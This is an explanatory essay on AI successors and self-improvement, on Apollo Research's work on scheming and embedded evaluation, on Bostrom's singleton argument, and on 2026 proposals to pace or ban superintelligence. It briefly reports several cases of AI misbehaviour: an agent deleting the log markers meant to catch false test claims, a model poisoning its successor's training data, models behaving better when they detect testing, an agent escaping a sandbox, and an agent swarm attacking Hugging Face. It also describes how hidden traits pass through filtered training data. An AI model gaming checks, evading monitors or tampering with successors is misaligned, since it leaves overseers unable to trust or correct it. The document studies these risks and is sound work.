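AI has helped design chips for several years, though mostly with parts of the job. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a program trained to arrange the large blocks of a chip. Google has used the program's layouts in several generations of its own AI processors. Other chip designers dispute that it works better than older software, and Google's researchers reply that these critics did not train it properly.

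Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer to a self-improvement loop. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that test well. One proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers included it in a forthcoming Google processor after checking that the circuit still worked. Another sped up a key part of the code for training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini was in effect helping to improve the chips and training of later Gemini models, though the improvements were small and people approved the changes.

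A program can also design a whole processor. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), a Chinese team reported generating one in under five hours from examples of its intended inputs and outputs. The chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of a 1991 Intel processor.

Manufacturing a new chip design takes months in a factory that costs billions of dollars and relies on machines and materials from many countries. A coding agent can rewrite its tools within an hour, but automating more of the chip design work won't end a successor's dependence on human chipmakers unless manufacturing is automated too. Running on more of the existing chips is much easier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the number of AI agents in the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, at about a thousand.

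### Whether values pass from one model to the next

Companies often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that such text can pass on the older model's traits even when no reader would find them in it. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They discarded every list that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

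Students picked up harmful traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher to write insecure code, which is known to make some models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They again filtered the numbers it generated, removing those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of an ordinary teacher.

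The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model, the network from which both were developed. A student built on the Chinese model Qwen2.5 did not acquire the preferences of a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about two networks that start from the same internal settings. If training has moved the teacher a small step, then a small step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any material, can't move the student in the opposite direction. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but training the student to imitate them nudges its settings towards the teacher's.

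The starting point therefore matters in a chain of successors. A company that keeps developing the same base model may pass on a hidden fault even after reading and filtering all the training text. Starting again with a fresh network should mostly prevent this, though the new model can still pick up bad habits from text that openly displays them. The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad, so intended values might be passed on in the same way. But relying on this would be reckless, since a designer could not choose which traits to pass on, and the students only partly acquired the teacher's traits.

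### AI that works on alignment

AI might also help people correct faults before a successor inherits them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improvement loop could make its agents safer or more transparent if the tests rewarded those qualities. When they tried this to stop agents from claiming tests they had never run, one agent instead removed the markers used to detect the false claims.

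Even an agent that obeyed its instructions would improve only in the ways the tests measured. Someone planning a successor also has to decide which dangers to look for and which research would reveal them.

The InnovationEval results raise a more practical worry. A model that oversells a training method might also oversell a safety method, and people would have to repeat much of the work to detect this.

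### The handoff inside companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, warns that AI companies could hand their research over to AI systems before anyone outside knew. Companies usually use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. If such a system speeds up research, the company has a reason to keep it in-house and use it to build a better one, which can speed up research further. Laws and tests that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover this process.

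Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the Senate subcommittee that people in AI companies are now like managers with AI employees. After the handoff, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. If control is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, such a board could lose the ability to sense what the company is doing while keeping its formal power to decide. Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

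Apollo Research is particularly concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to "poison its successor", which it might do by tampering with training data. Testers who see only the finished successor would have little chance of tracing the damage. Apollo Research (2026) also notes that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

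Training may hide evidence that the finished model is scheming. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. Earlier versions from the same training run might not yet have both traits, so they may be easier to catch. A developer could also remove the warning signs by accident. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning, they may teach it to write reassuring explanations without changing its goals.

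Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to examine training and internal use as they happen. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks whether models ever try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let six of its staff work inside the company for four months, as announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to assess four claims:

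- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The agreement gives the evaluators some independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

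The pilot's scope is narrower than the four claims suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", but Apollo has said the pilot falls short of a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A problem that begins in one model and takes effect in the next could easily fall outside that scope.

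### From one handover to many

Nobody has yet tracked a set of intended values through a long line of self-redesigning systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents, but they formed a branching tree rather than one long line, and all ran on models that the system could not change. The owl experiments covered only one handover, from a teacher model to a student model.

In both cases people also supplied a measure that stayed outside the process, either a set of coding problems or a question about the student's favourite animal. Such a measure matters more as the number of generations grows. A carpenter who cuts each plank to match the previous one may end up with a last plank much longer than the first, though no two neighbours differ visibly. Cutting every plank to match the first avoids this. Similarly, a developer who tests each model only against its predecessor could miss a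 slow change in values that a fixed measure would reveal. Drift over many generations therefore isn't inevitable, even if every handover is imperfect.

A fixed standard works only if the successor can't rewrite it and people can tell whether the successor really meets it. The first condition can fail even in a small experiment, as it did when the agent removed the markers from its logs. The second gets harder to meet as models improve, because a test designed for a coding assistant may reveal little about a system that runs a research programme. People would have to revise the standard, and if they needed the current model's help, that model would gain some influence over how they judged its successor.

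## A single world authority over how successors evolve

A developer that prevented all drift in its own models would still face the risk of drift in other developers' models. If successors vary, copy themselves and compete for resources, those that multiply fastest will eventually make up most of the population, whatever they value. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this process could eliminate everything people care about, and that under some conditions only a world authority could prevent it.

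### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom described two ways this might happen once minds run on computers. In the first, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. A mind that replaced its clumsy planning with a standard module would outperform one that didn't. After enough replacements, an economy of modules might go on inventing and building with no conscious beings left.

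In the second, minds remain conscious but only work. Bostrom suggested that humans joke, dance and make art partly because these habits are hard-to-fake signals of ability, which once helped people win mates and allies. A digital mind could prove its abilities by letting a customer inspect it, so it would gain nothing by dancing. Dancing would also take time and computing power that a rival could use to make more copies of itself.

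A country could subsidise minds that kept some leisure, or ban those that gave it up. But either policy would handicap its population against countries that had neither, so Bostrom concluded that the rules would have to cover everyone.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

The urgency of the problem depends on how fast minds can multiply. Suppose that "spenders" devote a tenth of their income to things they enjoy, while "savers" put everything into making more copies. If savers multiply at a rate *r*, spenders multiply at 0.9*r*, and the savers' advantage *s* is the difference, 0.1*r*. The savers' share of the population, *x*, then changes over time as follows:

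d*x*/d*t* = *s* *x*(1 − *x*)

The savers' share rises slowly while they are rare, because there are few to copy, and slowly again near the end, because few spenders are left to displace. The ratio of savers to spenders grows at the same percentage rate throughout. A population that starts with one saver in a million is therefore half savers after ln(999,999)/*s* years, or about 13.8/*s*.

| Savers double every | *s*, per year | Time until savers are one in a thousand | Time until half | Time until 999 in a thousand |
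|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.003 | 2,300 years | 4,600 years | 6,900 years |
| 8 months | 0.1 | 69 years | 138 years | 207 years |
| 25 days | 1 | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |

The rate in the first row is close to the growth rate of today's world economy, and at that speed a taste for music would be safe for millennia. Copying that takes few resources could move a population into the lower rows. The change would also be easy to miss. With *s* at 0.1, savers would make up less than a thousandth of the population for the first 69 years, and half of it after another 69.

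The equation describes shares, so spenders could keep multiplying while their share fell. They would suffer only when savers outbid them for something scarce, such as chips or electricity. The equation also holds the savers' advantage constant, although savers might do worse once few spenders were left to buy what they made.

### One agency at the top

Bostrom calls an authority that could stop this process a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

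A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or an upload that had become superintelligent and taken over the world. It might not have a government. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures would count as a singleton. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another would also count, once so many agents followed it that the rest did better by joining. A singleton could also leave its inhabitants free to pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does.

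The authority would steer evolution by changing which traits help a mind to multiply. In the middle row of the table, for example, savers multiply at a rate of 1 a year and spenders at 0.9. A levy that cut the savers' rate by 15%, to 0.85, would make them multiply more slowly than the spenders. While savers were rare, their share would then halve about every 14 years.

The levy works only if savers can't escape it. If a thousandth of the population lived beyond the authority's reach, went on saving and kept finding resources, they would make up half the total after 69 years. An authority on Earth might prevent this by controlling their supply of chips and power, but it would have much less control over settlers in space. Bostrom does not count a world government as a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

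He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton of some kind. Human organisation has grown from bands to states and international bodies, and better surveillance and lie detection could continue this trend, although cryptography might work against central control.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies Darwinian reasoning to AI products. At first, companies copy these products, rather than the products copying themselves. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some characteristics spread better than others. Hendrycks argues that commercial AI will meet all three conditions.

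In his example, one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it tends to perform better, and other companies adopt similar agents. As AI systems take over the design of their replacements, millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. Even if one developer built an unselfish system, more selfish systems would outcompete it.

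Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) argued that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from purely verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. The equation for savers and spenders is about the simplest such model. It gives the speed of the change once *s* is known, but it does not show that selfishness gives an AI system any advantage, which depends on who does the selecting.

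The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to domestication in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Dog breeders choose the animals that obey, so competition to reproduce makes dogs tamer. Companies and their customers could likewise choose docile AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be gravely dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision.

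Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, similarly distinguish two possibilities in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without human direction. Boudry objected in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the dangerous kind of evolution is further off than they suggest. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage does not justify delaying cost-effective prevention. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

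Domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks as long as humans decide which systems to copy. It doesn't apply to successors that copy themselves, because they would have no breeder. A singleton would in effect become the breeder for the whole world.

### Whether good values can compete

Even if every AI system faithfully served its owner, the owners would still compete. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Carlsmith thinks that human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but that human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked to advance them.

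Some of the remaining problems are races that every participant would rather avoid, such as the race to build up weapons. The participants can in principle solve these by agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they will. He is more worried that simply holding some values may put their holders at a disadvantage.

The strategy-stealing assumption is the usual reason for thinking that good values aren't a competitive disadvantage. A person with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, then use those resources for better ends. Spenders, for instance, could save as much as savers do and put off spending on things like music until the competition was over, though this would help little if the competition never ended.

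Carlsmith's main counterexample is a mind with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A rival that wanted to do something with the galaxy could not copy this strategy, because that would destroy the galaxy. It couldn't negotiate with the locusts either, because they like the waste. Good agents may also have more familiar handicaps, such as refusing to lie or having to protect frail biological humans whom their rivals can ignore.

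The case is far from certain. If defence is easier than attack in space, slower-growing civilisations could keep what they had. Carlsmith also does not think competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A locust world might not be entirely bleak, because its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and might therefore be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. The prospect alarms him, and he compares it to Cronus eating his children so they could not overthrow him.

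If only a narrow range of values is dangerous, a singleton could prohibit those values and leave other minds alone, rather than tax every mind that works too hard. This would be a much smaller job, but to enforce the ban, the singleton would still have to inspect the goals of minds that could edit those goals afterward.

### Whether post-biological minds would want to expand

The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced minds would compete in this way. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he finds it inconsistent to explain human expansion by biological drives and then expect more expansion from beings that have left biology behind. Uploads would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. He expects advanced civilisations to stay compact, like city-states, and use local resources very efficiently, because distance slows communication. The absence of visible galactic empires fits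 this picture, though he accepts that it doesn't prove it.

Ćirković may be right about most post-biological minds, but that wouldn't defeat Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require those minds to inherit any drive to reproduce. If one mind in a million liked making copies of itself and the rest were content with what they had, that mind's descendants would still spread. Ćirković himself observes that copying would take few resources for uploads, which would speed up the selection.

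His better reply is that expansion takes a lot of resources, especially against resistance, and that efficient city-states might contain a neighbour that tried to build an empire. This could work if they noticed in time and agreed to act, but doing so reliably would require some of the coordination that a singleton is supposed to provide.

Ćirković also warns that an empire can be turned into a tyranny more easily than a city-state can, because its rulers can use the forces of conquest against their own citizens. The warning applies to Bostrom's singleton, though Ćirković doesn't discuss it, because an authority that could stop any group of minds anywhere from multiplying would have to be at least as well armed as an empire.

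### Many centres of power

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue in *A World of Views* that world government is unworkable because technology changes society too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to direct it from the top. A tightly connected system can fail all at once when one part fails. Life has lasted for billions of years through a huge number of small experiments, most of which fail without much effect on the rest.

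Veitas and Weinbaum propose a society in which humans, AI systems and altered minds form overlapping communities, each held together by a shared view of the world. Anyone could join several communities or leave them. Communities would copy one another's successes, and a failure would affect only the community where it happened. The two cite open-source software as a precedent. Eight programmers informally started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 about half of the world's web servers ran it.

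Veitas and Weinbaum also answer the selection argument by suggesting that technology could make food, energy and safety so plentiful that most choices would no longer affect anyone's survival. Clothes once served mainly to protect the body, but when nearly everyone could keep warm, people began to choose them for style and status. Veitas and Weinbaum expect tastes and ideals, rather than scarcity, to direct evolution in a world of abundance.

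Minds that can copy themselves could end that abundance quickly. If resources grew a thousandfold, ten doublings of the population would return each mind's share to about its original size. Minds that doubled every eight months would get there in about seven years. Keeping failures local wouldn't help, because a mind that copied itself without limit would be a success by evolution's standards, and this system spreads successes.

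Veitas and Weinbaum want a common platform to maintain the conditions for abundance and let very different minds live side by side. If the platform could stop one community from multiplying at the others' expense, it would be close to one form of Bostrom's singleton, a self-enforcing moral code. Otherwise, abundance would depend on every community's restraint. They admit their proposal does not promise "a peaceful and safe world for every individual".

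### Mistakes that nobody could undo

The distributed alternative has an advantage when the people in charge are wrong. Bostrom concedes that a singleton concentrates risk in a single institution. When a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable.

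Human tyrannies also weaken when the ruler dies or officials change sides. An uploaded or machine ruler would not have to die, and it could staff every ministry with copies of its most loyal official.

A well-meaning authority could do lasting damage too. It would have to decide what humans value before it could favour minds that have it. A world authority founded in 1750 would probably have protected slavery and hereditary rule. One founded this century might adopt a mistaken test for consciousness and spend centuries subsidising machines that felt nothing and taxing minds that could suffer. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within its borders. This would expose errors, but the authority would still have to be willing to correct them.

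How much of this risk is worth taking depends partly on how fast selection works. If savers needed 138 years to reach half the population, people could spend decades counting them and trying milder remedies, such as treaties that slow development, before creating a power that nobody could remove. They would not have that time if savers needed only 14 years. The case for building a singleton early depends heavily on the size of the savers' advantage, which nobody knows.

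### Who would control the singleton

A single world authority, or singleton, would not necessarily give humans control. By definition, it can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and people who could stop it or reverse its decisions would be such a threat. Humans could control it only by being part of the agency that makes its decisions.

A world republic would let humans control how their successors evolve for as long as the voters remained more or less human. If citizens could copy themselves, selection would also act on the electorate, and savers who became a majority could vote to abolish the levy that held them back. A governing machine might keep its goals fixed, including any mistaken ones. An uploaded person who ruled alone could edit out their own doubts. A shared moral code would last only while its followers could tell who was obeying it, which would be difficult if minds could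 rewrite themselves after each check.

The authority would also need inspectors about as fast and numerous as the minds they inspected, so most of them would probably be copies of an AI system. The selection equation applies to them too. If some inspectors were slightly better at winning larger budgets and making more copies of themselves, that type would dominate the service over time, whether or not it was better at inspecting. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty when he asks whether anyone could stop selection at every level of a society at once.

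The authority could keep its inspectors from evolving by fixing their number and regularly restoring each one from a sealed original. But the minds they inspected would go on improving, so the original would eventually need replacing. Whoever approved the replacement would hold the real power over the authority, and that might be the old version of the inspector rather than any human.

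## Delays, capability limits and bans

Nobody is close to building a world authority that could steer the evolution of every successor. Governments and companies could act sooner to slow successors down or cap their abilities. Several proposals for doing so appeared in 2026, and they range from a wait of two or three months before a new AI model helps to build the next one to a halt that might last for decades.

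| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check and enforce it | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | US law, with an agency that could lengthen the wait | The passing of 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards, which would allow a higher limit |
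| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The abilities of new models and the use of AI chips | The US and China, by auditing each other | A ceiling that rises in stages, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| International halt | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Broad agreement that methods of aligning superintelligence work |

### A waiting period between models

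In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

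The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A "qualified agency" could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between full recursive self-improvement and the routine jobs that companies have long given to AI, such as writing code to filter training data.

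Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

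The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks both waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models, and that research would stop completely during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the escape by 84 days.

Research would not stop, however, because a company could keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to a simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two.

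The wait may be more useful for inspecting the model. If a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training data, evaluators need to examine it before it can do so. They could examine it seriously in 60 days but take little more than a first look in 14.

Changing the hardware would not by itself get around a rule about how companies use a model, but faster chips would let the previous model do more research during the wait, so a wait of the same length would slow progress less. The rule must also define clearly when a model counts as new. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting the code around a language model that never changed, so it would not have triggered a wait. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last.

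In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Amodei's answer is legislation, though until it passes, Anthropic decides how long it waits. He wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

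### A limit relative to people

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

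Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

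That is a fair description of the statement so far. The second principle could still become a real restriction, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Whether it does would depend on who judged the proof. In September, after an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while, but OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed.

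OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gave the correct piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one in two would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that ordinary benchmarks are easier to game and more open to interpretation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, replied that perplexity can be gamed too and doesn't track a model's full range of abilities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He also feared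 that limiting perplexity would push companies to make their gains in later stages of training.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over chip counts as a basis for limits because it measures the model itself. A developer that reached the same score with better algorithms or a new kind of processor would face the same limit.

Perplexity does not measure much of what makes a successor hard to control. The Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at coding without any change in its language model's perplexity. A thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. An upload might predict text no better than the person it came from, yet think a thousand times faster.

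Perplexity is also not an obvious way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models, which were plainly not superintelligent, predicted the next piece of text better than humans did. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need another measure of what people can do, such as whether they can follow and check a model's work.

### Plan A: a slowdown with a date

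The most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a story that describes, year by year, how the US and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the US government makes wise choices while every other government acts in its own interest, including by cheating.

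Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In its scenario, a US president concludes in the late 2020s that the country cannot slow down alone without losing its lead, and offers China joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, both countries declare their computing facilities, and the world pauses the training of new models while they negotiate.

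Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Verification has three parts:

- **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors from both countries make sure that these factories supply only licensed customers.
- **Existing chips.** Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators trace others through sales records. The forecasters estimate that a government could find 98.5% of them.
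- **Use.** The chips go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install and check equipment that monitors what the computers are doing. This equipment would take one or two years to develop.

From the early 2030s, existing AI companies train stronger models under a shared limit on capabilities. The US and China raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo told Axios that companies would have to disclose "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

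This is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that the economy would still roughly double every year. The governments confine this growth to special zones that all parties can monitor, because growth that fast could start an arms race.

In the mid-2030s the limit on AI capability stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. The world then uses millions or even billions of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Because nobody assumes that the systems are trustworthy, network connections are kept so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each model's actions and refer anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also build deliberately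 misaligned models under tight security to learn how they behave.

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes final authority over nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep the "policy layer" and still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI would refuse if a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no good reason.

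In the story, the aligned systems begin building superintelligence soon after this handover, and it then advises human governments on the long-term future. Alexander adds that if the systems needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them wait.

If control means setting goals, seeing what is happening and being able to reverse it, humans would keep control of most policy after 2040 but lose it over the matters that could destroy them. People disagree about whether humans should give up even that much. The years before 2040 also matter for control because people would decide then what values the AI systems should have. Alexander expects each country to choose for itself or leave the choice to companies and individuals, with the AI systems bargaining over any conflicts.

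### Where Plan A could fail

The plan sets a date because its makers don't expect the agreement to last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If the AI agreement collapsed before researchers solved alignment, the race would resume.

Chips that inspectors never find are another reason to hurry. The forecasters assume that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train a dangerous military AI, and they calculate that China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage this way. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on scattered computers that no inspector could find.

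Alexander acknowledges that the security measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan depends on stopping development at the capability ceiling in time. It also relies on systems that may be misaligned to help solve alignment. He hopes that models at the level of top human experts will still be similar enough to today's for current methods to mostly work, and the guarded data centres would be the protection if those methods fail.

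Politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. The objection is strong, because better inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises but can't make either side want the deal. Kokotajlo accepts that his audience is "probably not going to listen" but thinks a good plan is worth recommending anyway.

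A reader of the announcement also warned that a government that really believed in superintelligence might take over the AI companies instead of regulating them. The deal could still hold, but two states would have control, rather than many companies under public scrutiny.

### Outlawing superintelligence

Some politicians want to ban superintelligence rather than delay it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

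In November, the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* objected that the bill would make existing systems illegal. Any list of early warning signs faces this objection, because a trait that identifies a dangerous successor early will probably describe some harmless software too. A law against programs that rewrite their own code, for instance, would cover coding agents that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

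Like a limit on perplexity, a ban on traits would apply whatever the system ran on. But inspectors would have to test the system to find a trait, whereas they can count chips from outside. A successor that could edit itself might not have the trait when tested. An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

### The case for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Researchers at the institute earlier studied how an agent could trust a successor it had designed.

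Scher and colleagues start their case with how companies make AI. Companies adjust billions of numbers in a model until it behaves well in training, without writing its goals in directly. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will act in a new situation, and companies have not managed to stop present models from lying or exploiting loopholes. The hardest problems may appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk.

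A country that stopped alone would gain little. By one estimate, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their agreement limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

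The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against violators and could escalate to other ways of disrupting their projects. It might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a carefully monitored global project was ready to build it.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating powers that a government could abuse. They reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom.

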